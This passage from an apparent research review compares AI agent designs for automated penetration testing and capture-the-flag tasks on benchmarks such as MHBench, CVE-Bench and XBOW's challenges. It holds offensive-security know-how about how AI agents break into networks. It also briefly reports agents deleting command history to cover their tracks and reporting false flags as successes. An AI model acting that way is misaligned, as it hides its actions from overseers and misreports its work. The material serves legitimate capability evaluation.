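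D-CIPHER provides the best evidence here in favour of a planner. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it solved 51 of 192 tasks over four attempts, using 612,000 input tokens per task. A lone agent with similar tools solved 35, using 547,000. The plain lone agent solved 39 in 16 attempts, using about eight times as many tokens as D-CIPHER. D-CIPHER also beat both lone agents with each of the other three models, though sometimes narrowly.

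There are reasons to be careful about these comparisons. The lone agents were limited to 30 steps, while the teams kept their default settings. With DeepSeek-V3.1, D-CIPHER also ran about four times as long as the similar lone agent, so it may have taken many more actions for the same number of tokens. The token records are unreliable too, because one set of figures lists an average of only 670 tokens per run for that lone agent, far too few for a serious attempt. Fan and colleagues warn that token counts aren't fully comparable. They also had little incentive to tune the teams, which were rivals to their own system.

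The grading also needed repairs. An audit of CVE-Bench had found that one check gave credit for a database attack if a command appeared in the logs, even if the database never ran it. Fan and colleagues used a corrected version and fixed another fault that could let WordPress's own startup changes count as a successful attack. With only 40 tasks, errors like these can easily be larger than the difference between two systems.

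Even so, the results are some evidence against the idea that teams win only by making more attempts. The plain lone agent gained an average of only 1.4 percentage points when it went from four attempts to 16, yet D-CIPHER and T-Agent solved some tasks that it missed in every attempt.

The self-revising agent also got past that limit. It had the highest score in all 16 combinations and used 17.5% fewer tokens than the 16 plain attempts. After a failure, the system summarised what had happened, diagnosed the problem and produced several new versions of the agent. Only one agent carried out each attack, although some developers would count the steps between attacks as work by other agents. The self-revising agent had more attempts than the teams, so its scores don't prove that its design is better, but they suggest that a lone agent can get much of the benefit of a planner by learning from its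 failures.

The base models in all these tests now look weak. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, given no descriptions of the flaws, scored 90% on 34 of the tasks in the first version of CVE-Bench. That score is not directly comparable with those on the corrected version, but it leaves little room for a team to improve.

### What an ablation can isolate

Ablations and comparisons of two finished systems do not show how well the best lone agent would do if its developers put as much effort into it as others put into a team. HPTSA's developers designed its specialists to work under a manager, so removing the manager was bound to leave a system no one would have chosen to build.

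Results from different systems are also hard to combine. He et al. similarly concluded that the gains of domain-specific penetration-testing frameworks are hard to compare because their developers use different benchmarks. Even in the common retest, each team was tested on only one set of targets, except T-Agent, which was tested on two versions of CVE-Bench. D-CIPHER's better performance could therefore come from its design or from capture-the-flag tasks being well suited to delegation.

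### Teams that mix base models

A team could also benefit from combining models with different strengths. The clearest test in security comes from XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing and ran the test on its own benchmark. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes an agent that picks one of two models at random for each step. The models share one conversation, and each treats the other's earlier messages as its own. The agent had 80 steps to demonstrate a given kind of vulnerability in a given part of a website.

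Ziegler compared pairs of runs, counting a challenge as solved if either run succeeded:

| Pair of runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two with Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |
| Two with Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| One with each model | 57.2% |
| Two that switched between models | 68.8% |

The total number of model calls was the same, so the gain didn't come from more attempts. Running the two models separately didn't help. Ziegler's explanation is that some challenges need several good ideas, and each model tends to produce different ones. The gain was largest when the models succeeded on different challenges. Mixing models from the same provider only gave a result close to their average.

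Outside security, the evidence is weaker. SWE-bench (2025), a benchmark project for programming agents, tried the same idea on 50 coding tasks. Switching between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 39 tasks, compared with 32 and 33 for the models alone. But GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31, and a mix of all three solved 33. With only 50 tasks, the one good result could be partly luck, especially as it was the best of several combinations.

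XBOW's agent has one history and no division of work, so it is not a team in the usual sense. To show that different models benefit from working as a team, an evaluator should therefore compare the team with a single agent that switches between the same models.

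## Controlled tests of models connected to attack tools

In controlled tests, better tools have made a much bigger difference than planners. The most striking case is Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's broad instructions into working attacks. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated networks. The model reached at least one of its targets in 37 networks with the toolkit, but in only 3 with an ordinary command line. Incalmo came with ready-made exploits, however, which may account for some of the gap.

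### Why agents with a plain command line failed

Singer and colleagues first tried existing systems on ten of the networks. They tested CyberSecEval3 and CAI, which are automatic agents; PentestGPT, which recommends commands for a person to enter; and MITRE's Caldera, a conventional program with more than 1,000 built-in attack actions. They also made a command-line agent, ExpertPromptShell, whose prompt they wrote with a security expert at a leading AI company. ExpertPromptShell was the only system to make real progress, but it got data from only two networks.

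To find out what went wrong, the researchers wrote a reference solution for each network and compared the agents' logs with it. They examined ExpertPromptShell most closely, on the two networks where it had done best. Depending on the base model and the network, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant. When it attempted a relevant task, it used incorrect commands 6% to 41% of the time.

The first figure probably makes the agent look worse than it was. The people who wrote the solutions knew where the flaws were, while the agent had to search for them, and any search includes some dead ends. The researchers give password guessing as an example of irrelevant work, but in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a newer agent gained full control of machines on one of the same networks by guessing a default password. Other wasted effort is harder to defend.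 PentestGPT often tried to cover its tracks by deleting the command history on the tester's own machine, and Caldera frequently attacked the machine it was running on.

The incorrect commands were mostly in exploits and network scans. These mistakes can greatly limit what an agent finds, because an agent that fails to break into one machine never sees the flaws on the machines behind it. *KaliBench* (2026), a test of whether models can write single commands for security tools, found a similar weakness. Once the researchers narrowed the list of possible tools, models mostly chose the right one, but they still got the options and values wrong. Giving them the tool's documentation helped most, which suggests that they often understood the request but didn't know the tool well enough.

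ExpertPromptShell also had trouble keeping control of machines. It often reran an exploit for each command, so it had to repeat an unreliable step many times. Its context filled up quickly too. In one run it issued 108 commands and ended with 54,000 tokens of history, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command. Singer and colleagues think this made it harder for the model to stick to a plan, but they didn't test that separately.

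### How Incalmo divides the work

With Incalmo, the model no longer writes attack commands. It chooses among five high-level tasks:

- scan a network
- move to another machine
- gain higher permissions on a machine
- search a machine for important data and passwords
- copy data back to the attacker

An ordinary program carries out each task. Singer and colleagues call these programs "task agents", but the programs contain no language model, so they are tools rather than agents. When the model requests a move to a particular machine, for example, the program looks up possible routes, searches a library for an exploit that matches a flaw on that machine, and runs it. The model writes its requests as short pieces of Python code, so it can request the same task on dozens of machines at once.

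Three services support the model and the programs. The first records the machines, open services and passwords found so far, and the model can query it instead of rereading old output. The second uses this record to work out possible attack paths. The third maintains control of compromised machines, which avoids breaking in again for every command.

Singer and colleagues describe one run on a simulated version of the network that attackers breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Sonnet 4 scanned the public web servers and broke into one that gave it no further access. It then broke into the other, found login details for the databases and began copying their data. Incalmo could copy the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

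### Results across networks and models

The 40 networks make up a benchmark called MHBench, and each has between 22 and 50 machines. The researchers designed ten by hand, based on real breaches and common layouts, and used a program to generate the other 30. Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. A network counted as a success if the system obtained at least one critical asset, such as a sensitive database or an important machine, in any of the five trials.

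That measure is generous, but Incalmo was also reliable. With Sonnet 4, it succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks and in at least one trial on nine others, so between 75% and 88% of its trials must have succeeded. For ExpertPromptShell, the figure was at most 6%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, though it could explain most of the differences between teams and lone agents.

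Incalmo usually obtained some of a network's critical assets but seldom all of them. Over five trials combined, it obtained all of them in only 9 of the 40 networks and at least half in 21. ExpertPromptShell never obtained more than 24% of a network's critical assets. In some Incalmo trials, the model stopped after obtaining one asset, although it could have used the attack-path service to find its next step. The three networks where Incalmo failed completely required scans from both outside and inside the network, and the model didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two could give different results.

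Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most about $15 in model fees.

The researchers also tried ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the ten hand-designed networks. Each model succeeded on six to nine of them. Small models did surprisingly well. Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied the data from every database in the Equifax network, where the larger Sonnet 4 with a command line had copied a single file. Haiku was less efficient, though. In one trial on another network, it broke into all 15 web servers twice, wasting 35 minutes.

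Weak and strong models had fairly similar results, probably because Incalmo handled most of the steps that weak models can't do. The comparison doesn't include the strongest models available at the time, because OpenAI's safeguards stopped its reasoning models from carrying out attacks.

### Reliable tools or more agents

Singer and colleagues used the same ten networks to test which parts of Incalmo mattered. In one version, the models couldn't query the network record or the attack paths, although the programs carrying out their requests still could. Each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks, so this access helped but wasn't essential.

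When the researchers replaced the high-level tasks with 19 low-level actions, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit, but left the services in place, none of the ten models succeeded on any network.

The best comparison of tools and teams replaced Incalmo's ordinary programs with language models. Sonnet 3.5 planned, and five more Sonnet 3.5 agents carried out the tasks. The resulting planner-led team, much like HPTSA, failed on all three networks the researchers tried. They report similar results with Sonnet 4. The planner and the division of work were the same as before, so the problem was that the sub-agents were less reliable than the programs. This is fairly direct evidence that reliable tools matter more than extra agents, at least for attacks with many steps.

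Replacing one program at a time with a language model reduced performance much less. When a model handled only the moves between machines, the system still obtained critical assets in all three networks. This is expected, because each additional task given to a model is another point where the attack can fail. Suppose the programs always work and a language model completes each kind of task 70% of the time. An attack that needs each of the five tasks once would succeed 70% of the time with one program replaced, but only 17% of the time with all five replaced.

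This test provides limited evidence because it used only three networks and allowed each sub-agent only ten interactions with its environment per task. With more interactions, a sub-agent that had made a mistake in a complicated exploit might have fixed it.

### Whether the toolkit already held the answers

Incalmo's library contained exploits for flaws in the test networks, so the model may have needed to do little more than request them in a sensible order. When Anthropic described an earlier version of the research in June 2025, it acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind, and that Incalmo would need new tools to threaten real networks.

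A step-by-step comparison that Anthropic published in January 2026 shows how much the Incalmo toolkit did on the Equifax network. With a command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched files on its own machine, judged the environment too restricted and stopped without ever scanning the target network. With the toolkit, one request returned the web servers and their open services. A second request identified the flaw, ran the exploit and took control of a server. The model didn't need to recognise the flaw or have any knowledge of how to exploit it. Sonnet 4.5 later recognised and exploited the flaw from its own knowledge, but only in two of five trials.

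Incalmo can't have succeeded on the 30 generated networks by following a fixed route, because their layouts were new. But the networks still contained known flaws and misconfigurations, and Singer and colleagues don't attribute any of the three complete failures to a missing exploit, so Incalmo's library seems to have covered what the model needed.

The version with 19 low-level actions never succeeded, even though it still included ready-made exploits. Having the right exploit wasn't enough, because the model also needed a simple way to use it.

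This reply is only partial, because the low-level version may have been unusually awkward. It limited the model to the 19 actions and didn't let it write its own commands. ExpertPromptShell, which could choose its own commands but had no special library, got some data from two of the same networks, so by this measure the low-level version did worse than having no toolkit. A more useful comparison would give a command-line agent the same exploit library. The researchers could also remove an exploit that the full system needs and see whether the model finds another way in.

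### Known flaws and absent defenders

Incalmo's results apply only to known vulnerabilities. The researchers say others could add tools for finding new ones, but they didn't test this. One researcher, Lucas, works at Anthropic, which made the model in the main comparison. The team released its code and benchmark, so others can check the results.

The networks also had no defenders. To test how much that matters, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, added AI defenders to two MHBench networks. Their attacker used Claude Opus 4.6 with standard security tools but without Incalmo. In an hour without defenders, it captured all six flags on a 6-machine network and 20 of 30 on a 30-machine network. It captured no flags on either network when defenders secured every machine.

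A defender on just one machine made little difference. The attacker still captured four of the six flags on the small network, because it found the same flaw on a second web server. It captured between 18 and 21 flags on the large network, depending on which machine had the defender.

The complete defences were probably stricter than most companies could accept. On the larger network, the defenders' firewall settings made every server unreachable, which would presumably keep out customers and staff too. The defenders also had full administrative access and knew the network's layout. Even so, these results are a good reason not to assume that attacks which work on undefended networks would also work on defended ones.

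### Tests that remove particular tools

Incalmo changes almost everything about how a model acts, but other researchers have removed individual tools from an agent. Basic agents send a command, wait for it to finish and then read the output. This works badly with a debugger, which pauses a program so that the user can inspect it, or with a server that requires a back-and-forth exchange. He et al. consider access to interactive tools one of the main gaps between agents and human experts on capture-the-flag tasks. The EnIGMA agent includes interactive debugging to close this gap.

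*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes CTFAgent, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo. CTFAgent can exchange messages with a server line by line and receives hints when it misuses a tool. It also has a better decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into something close to readable code.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) covers a different task, finding vulnerabilities in source code. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a third task. Its agent, K-Repro, receives a security patch for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and tries to trigger the flaw the patch fixed. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed tools from each system. The K-Repro figures are for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the stronger of its two models.

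| Task | What the researchers removed | Solved with it | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, easier set | Interactive commands, better tools and hints | 73 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Capture-the-flag, harder set | Interactive commands, better tools and hints | 18 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Tools that observe the program as it runs | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Background fuzzer | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
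| Triggering kernel flaws | Debugger | 56 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Triggering kernel flaws | Specialised command-line programs | 56 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

On the easier set, the full CTFAgent system identified the flaw in 82 tasks and solved 73. Without its tools and hints, it identified the flaw in 69 and solved 61. In both cases it solved almost the same share of the tasks whose flaw it had identified, which suggests that most of the benefit came from understanding the task. CTFAgent's developers instead conclude that the tools mainly helped it exploit flaws it had already identified. The better decompiler may have improved its understanding, but the researchers removed the tools and hints together, so it's impossible to be sure.

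K-Repro hardly needed its debugger, and removing it made no difference with the weaker model. In ten successful runs that Pu and colleagues examined, the agent mostly used the debugger to confirm conclusions it had already reached, and rarely changed its approach as a result. Removing the specialised command-line programs lowered the stronger model's score by ten points and raised the weaker one's by three, but neither change was statistically significant. When the researchers reran the stronger model with all its tools, its score fell from 56 to 52 and the outcome changed for 18 flaws.

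The agent also found ways to work without the missing tools. In one case, it wrote a faulty message to the kernel and, when it had a ready-made program available, used that to get around the problem. Without the program, it read the kernel's source code, found its mistake and corrected the message. A capable model may therefore not need a particular tool if it has time to do the work itself.

Information about the flaw mattered more than either set of tools. When Pu and colleagues withheld the developers' description of each patch, the success rate fell from 56% to 39% with the stronger model and from 47% to 36% with the weaker one.

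In *DebugHarness* (2026), however, a debugger clearly helped an agent repair flaws in how programs handle memory. One possible reason for the difference is that K-Repro starts with a patch, which already shows roughly where the flaw is, while an agent repairing a program has to find the flaw's cause.

Agents seem to benefit most from tools that provide information they couldn't easily work out themselves. Removing FuzzingBrain V2's background fuzzer had little effect, apart from making it slower. But without the tools that observe a running program, it couldn't check whether its inputs were reaching the target code, and it found only one of the 12 hardest vulnerabilities, compared with nine for the full system.

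In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) got similar results with PAGENT, an agent that receives the location of a suspected flaw and tries to write an input that triggers it. Before it starts, one program analyses the source code to find how an input could reach that location. After each failed attempt, a second program records which parts of the code ran. Removing the second program reduced the number of successes by about 25% with DeepSeek 3.1 and 42% with DeepSeek 3.2. The advance analysis also helped, especially with the weaker DeepSeek 3.1. On its own, it more than doubled that model's success rate compared with no guidance.

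With DeepSeek 3.2, PAGENT triggered 130 of 203 vulnerabilities, while an existing agent using GPT-5 triggered 56. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either system, because PAGENT was given the exact location of each flaw, while the GPT-5 agent was given a written description and a record of the function calls that led to the crash. More than half of the vulnerabilities also came from a single project, a set of programming tools called binutils, where PAGENT triggered 64 of 105 and the GPT-5 agent only 19. PAGENT's lead was smaller on the other projects, where it triggered 66 of 98 and the GPT-5 agent triggered 37.

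## Comparisons of many agent frameworks on the same tasks

Researchers have also run many published frameworks (complete scaffolds for penetration testing) on the same tasks with the same base model. The number of agents predicted success poorly. In the largest of these comparisons, Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source frameworks and two general coding agents. The two best frameworks were teams, but three of the top six were single agents. The coding agents beat most of the specialised frameworks, though they were given little more than a short prompt.

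### Fifteen systems on 22 web challenges

All 15 systems used the base model DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. Each system attempted 22 web challenges published by XBOW twice. Nine challenges were easy, nine medium and four hard. A captured flag earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, for a maximum of 130. More than 15 people with security backgrounds then spent over four months reading more than 1,500 logs from this test and its follow-ups.

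| System | Agents in use | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Several | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1ao | Several | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | One | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Several | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| Kimi CLI, short prompt | One | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | One | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | One | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
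| CyberStrikeAI | One | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | Several | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | Several | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | Several | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | Several | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | Several | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| VulnBot | Several | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT | Several | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The three single-agent frameworks averaged 67 points and the other ten averaged 51, but that doesn't necessarily mean working alone is better. Two of the three, XBow-Competition and Tinyctfer, are built on Kimi CLI and Claude Code, mature commercial coding agents that already manage long histories fairly well. The third, CyberStrikeAI, uses its developers' own scaffold and scored 55, close to the average for the teams.

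Whether a framework counts as a single agent or a team can also depend on its base model. XBow-Competition includes a sub-agent, but the main agent never called it when running on DeepSeek. When Peng and colleagues switched the base model to Claude Opus 4.6, the main agent began delegating work on some of the harder challenges.

Differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. If a framework had an even chance of solving each of four medium challenges and always got the same result on the rest, its score over two runs would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two such frameworks' scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The test can distinguish CTFSOLVER from VulnBot, but not from LuaN1ao.

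Specialising the coding agents added little to their scores. XBow-Competition scored 5 points more than plain Kimi CLI, and Tinyctfer scored 1 point less than plain Claude Code. Tinyctfer makes the model write and run a Python script to test each suspected flaw. On one challenge, plain Claude Code sent requests straight from the terminal and could read the website's exact error messages, while Tinyctfer recorded only that the site had blocked the attempt.

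The coding agents did worse on the hard challenges, where each captured one flag in eight attempts. LuaN1ao did best with three flags, but the difference is very small.

### Memory and communication

Peng and colleagues consider memory the main factor separating the frameworks. A system has to keep the facts it discovers and put them in front of the model when they matter, and many of the weaker frameworks did this badly:

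- CHYing shortened its history by keeping only the last ten messages, so it lost early discoveries. Its developers had written a tool for saving findings but never connected it to any of the agents.
- H-Pentest condensed its history whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, often before the agent could tell which details were important.
- Cruiser checked for findings worth saving only once every six rounds.

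Tinyctfer's agent wrote many notes but read them in only two runs. In one of those runs, the notes led it to keep repeating an attack that didn't work.

The stronger frameworks avoided these problems in several ways. SickHackShark adds its saved notes to the prompt at every step, so the model doesn't have to look them up. LuaN1ao's agents read and update a graph of tasks and another of evidence instead of relying on messages to each other. CTFSOLVER keeps each history short. One agent explores the site and suggests attacks, then several identical agents try them in parallel for up to 30 rounds each. When one succeeds, the system stops the others. Peng and colleagues say the parallel phase is more like several independent agents than a closely coordinated team.

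Poor communication hurt several of the other teams. When an attack failed, the executor in sub-agent-autopt reported so little that the planner often assigned nearly the same task again. H-Pentest's three planners sometimes gave the executor conflicting advice. VulnBot's later stages couldn't make up for information that the first stage had missed, which supports the earlier suspicion that its fixed stages held it back.

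Memory is a better explanation for the scores than the number of agents because it accounts for good and bad results among both single agents and teams. But Peng and colleagues looked for causes after seeing the scores, and they didn't test this explanation by swapping or removing memory systems.

Deng and colleagues provide some experimental support for this. They gave three older models 50 penetration-testing instructions and filled the models' context windows with realistic logs. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full. Newer models may be less affected.

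David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, tested coordination more directly. They compared five ways of organising agents, with the same prompts, tools and budget limit, in 600 runs across three base models and 20 small targets. Three agents working separately confirmed the right vulnerability in 64.2% of runs, a single agent in 50.8%, and a planner-led team in 36.7%. The planner-led team's low score is weak evidence about planners in general, because that team tested only its top suspicion while the single agent could work through a whole list.

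The three separate agents didn't communicate, so they were effectively three attempts by a single agent, with the system keeping the best result. They cost about three times as much per run. The extra attempts helped more when the agents couldn't see the target's source code (20 percentage points) than when they could (7 points), probably because an agent without the code has to guess more.

### Knowledge bases and larger toolsets

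Six of the frameworks in Peng and colleagues' test had a knowledge base of security notes and sample attacks. Four of the six scored higher without it.

| Framework | With knowledge base | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 |

Most of these changes could be due to chance. Cruiser's is the largest, and the logs show a possible cause. Its knowledge base contained sample passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it failed to get past simple login pages. Without them, it found the right passwords by itself. But the agent completed a lookup in only 9 of its 44 runs, and it captured seven more flags without the knowledge base. Unless the lookups caused nearly all of those nine runs to fail, luck probably contributed too.

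Irrelevant information also misled other agents. On one challenge, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition retrieved notes about a flaw in login tokens and pursued it, although the solution did not involve that flaw. Both eventually gave up on it, but a less persistent agent might not have recovered.

A knowledge base helped most when it contained a working exploit for the exact flaw. One easy challenge used a known vulnerability in web server software. Across the 15 systems, 25 of 30 runs identified it, but only eight exploited it fully. CTFSOLVER succeeded both times because it automatically runs the test scripts in its knowledge base on every page it finds, and one of them covered this flaw. Without the knowledge base it failed both times, which accounts for the whole 4-point drop in its score. As with Incalmo's exploit library, the benefit came from code that the model didn't have to write.

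Adding more tools made little difference. CyberStrikeAI scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115. With 115 tools, the agent failed a medium challenge that it solved with 30, even though the larger set included a tool designed for that challenge's flaw. The agent never used it. Long tool lists also take up context, about 7,000 tokens in SickHackShark's case.

CyberStrikeAI's agent wrote more of its own scripts when it had fewer tools. Peng and colleagues conclude that scripts can't fully replace specialised tools on hard challenges, but their only evidence is a single hard flag, which the agent captured with 115 tools and not with 30. The test also doesn't show how much the first 30 tools helped.

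### Chained vulnerabilities and false successes

One medium-difficulty challenge required the agent to combine a file upload with a flaw in the software that builds the site's pages. This should be a good test of memory, because the agent has to remember the first weakness when it finds the second. Of the 30 runs, 10 didn't find all the weaknesses, 11 found them but didn't try to combine them, 4 tried to combine them and failed, and 5 succeeded.

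CTFSOLVER, LuaN1ao, SickHackShark and the two coding agents each succeeded once. Peng and colleagues credit the successes of LuaN1ao and SickHackShark to the explicit records they kept of their findings, and regard CTFSOLVER's success as a coincidence. However, the coding agents succeeded just as often without any special memory for penetration testing. A better model made a clearer difference. The three single-agent frameworks all failed with DeepSeek but succeeded consistently with Claude Opus 4.6.

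SickHackShark nearly succeeded twice. In its other run, it completed the chain but mistook its own test text for the flag and stopped.

False successes like this were common. Peng and colleagues list 28 cases from six of the 13 frameworks in their detailed count, although they write in their introduction that eight were affected. CHYing alone reported false flags on nine of the 22 challenges. In most cases, the agent found text that resembled a flag, such as an encoded message on a home page, and didn't check it. In others, the framework was at fault. One run of sub-agent-autopt ended because the model had written a placeholder that the framework's matching rule accepted as a flag.

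Stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, still reported false flags in later tests. Some low scores therefore reflect bad stopping rules as well as weak hacking. False reports could be harder to catch on a real target, which has no flag to check against.

### Token costs on hard challenges

Single agents called the model fewer times, but each call cost more as their histories grew. The table compares the best team with the best single-agent framework on the hard challenges they solved.

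| Base model | CTFSOLVER, tokens per success | Per call | XBow-Competition, tokens per success | Per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.95 million | 16,000 | 4.63 million | 44,000 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 1.59 million | 15,000 | 1.92 million | 37,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 million | 20,000 | 1.26 million | 27,000 |

CTFSOLVER used fewer tokens per call with all three models because each of its agents had a short history. But it made more calls, so its total token use was lower with only two of the models. Each average covers two to five successful runs and excludes failed runs.

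### PentestGPT v2

Deng and colleagues compared fewer systems but tested them at three levels of realism. The simplest tasks were XBOW's full set of 104 web challenges. The second level was 13 practice machines, which an agent had to take over completely, and the third was GOAD, a simulated company network with five Windows machines. They ran five existing systems with four base models and reported the best of three runs.

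The researchers then examined 200 failed runs. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or piece of knowledge, or got a command wrong. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but forgot earlier findings, spent too long on one approach, never moved from gathering information to attacking, or failed to connect the steps. Problems with tools and knowledge caused 68% of the failures on the web challenges, while problems with planning and memory caused 79% of those on GOAD.

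Deng and colleagues designed PentestGPT v2 to address both kinds of problem. They describe it as a single agent, although He and colleagues list it as multi-agent. It has 38 security tools with standard input and output formats, a collection of reference documents, and a database that stores machines, passwords and vulnerabilities outside the prompt. It also gives each possible line of attack a difficulty score:

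difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other lines of attack. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate so far. If the score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. If it is below 0.3, the agent tries to exploit the flaw, and in between, the model decides which to do. The agent drops a line that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts. For example, a line with the most steps remaining (H = 1), weak evidence (E = 0.3), a context window that is 60% full and a 10% success rate would score 0.81.

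The researchers started with an agent that had only a terminal, then added the parts one at a time. These results are for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

| Version | Web challenges | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tools and reference documents added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Difficulty-based search added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| External memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |
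| Best existing system | 61% | 9 | 2 |

The terminal-only agent did about as well as the four existing systems in this comparison, which solved 50% to 61% of the web challenges. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' results for coding agents. The tools helped most on the web challenges and made no difference on GOAD, where only the search method and memory helped. PentestGPT v2 therefore seems to get some of a planner's benefits without a team, like the self-revising agent in *CyberEvolver*. However, each gain on GOAD was only one machine, and adding the parts in a different order could have changed how much each seemed to contribute.

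The search method can also abandon an attack too soon. The one practice machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to take over used a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the right service but dropped it after three failed attempts. The difficulty score couldn't distinguish an impossible attack from an unfamiliar one.

### Separating the model from the architecture

A better model often helps more than a more elaborate agent structure. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple single agent solved 9 of 30 XBOW challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5, counting a challenge as solved if any of three runs succeeded. Adding an evaluator to check the agent's actions, and then a planner as well, left the total at 19. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 also solved 19 in a single run.

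The planner and evaluator made the agent more reliable. The number of challenges it solved in all three runs rose from 12 to 16, and the average cost fell from $0.90 to $0.59, although each run took almost three times as long. HPTSA also seemed to gain more in reliability than in the range of flaws it could exploit.

Peng and colleagues tried five base models in two of their frameworks:

| Base model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition |
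|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 91 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

On average, the best model scored 38 points more than the worst, while CTFSOLVER scored 10 points more than XBow-Competition. Deng and colleagues found a larger difference between frameworks than between models. On the web challenges, PentestGPT v2 beat the best existing system by 24 to 31 percentage points with each of three reasoning models, while its score varied by 12 points between models. How much the model and the framework each contribute depends on how different the chosen models and frameworks are, so there is no general figure for either.

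The two contributions also overlap. XBow-Competition ends a run when the model sends a message without a tool request, and GPT-5.2 sometimes did this after about 20 of the 100 rounds allowed. CTFSOLVER's limit of 30 rounds per agent stopped Gemini when it was close to solving some challenges. Gemini captured three hard flags with XBow-Competition and none with CTFSOLVER. Changing one rule in either framework might have changed the ranking of the models.

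Deng and colleagues also argue that the differences between existing systems shrink as models improve. On the web challenges, scores ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so the gap fell from 12 points to 9. They say the gap shrank by over half, which is roughly true only if it is measured relative to the lowest score. On the practice machines, they report that the gap fell from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, a system designed for Windows company networks. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four, because Cochise compromised four machines with either model while the best system improved from six to eight.

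### Budgets, task choice and public solutions

Each of these comparisons used the same models, tasks and grading for every system, but the budgets and tools varied. Peng and colleagues mostly kept each framework's default limit on rounds, so some systems could work for longer than others. Deng and colleagues let the existing systems keep their own tools and default settings. PentestGPT v2's lead therefore comes from both better tools and a better search method, and the other systems might have scored higher if their developers had tuned them for the new models.

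Most of the tasks may also have been too small to need a team. Eighteen of Peng and colleagues' 22 challenges were easy or medium, and each involved a single web application. Each system attempted the four hard challenges twice, so the evidence on hard tasks comes from only eight attempts per system. GOAD is more realistic, but it has just five machines.

Another problem is that the models may have seen public walkthroughs for the 13 practice machines in training. XBOW hasn't published official solutions to its challenges, and the files include a marker meant to keep them out of training data, but this works only if AI developers comply. He and colleagues cite CTFusion, a benchmark whose creators found 71 cases of memorised answers. Success fell by 29% when they removed these cases.

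One test of PentestGPT v2 used tasks without public solutions. From May to August 2025, it competed on 13 newly released machines on the training site Hack The Box, using Claude Opus 4.1. It compromised ten of them, including all eight easy and medium ones, and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. This is good evidence that it can solve unfamiliar tasks, but the researchers didn't run a simpler agent on the same machines, so the result doesn't show how much the architecture helped.

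Memorised solutions would raise the scores of both single agents and teams, but they could still distort the comparison. An agent that has memorised the solution has little need for a planner or a good memory system, so tests with public solutions may understate how much either helps on a new target.

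## Whether the benefit of agent structure shrinks as models improve

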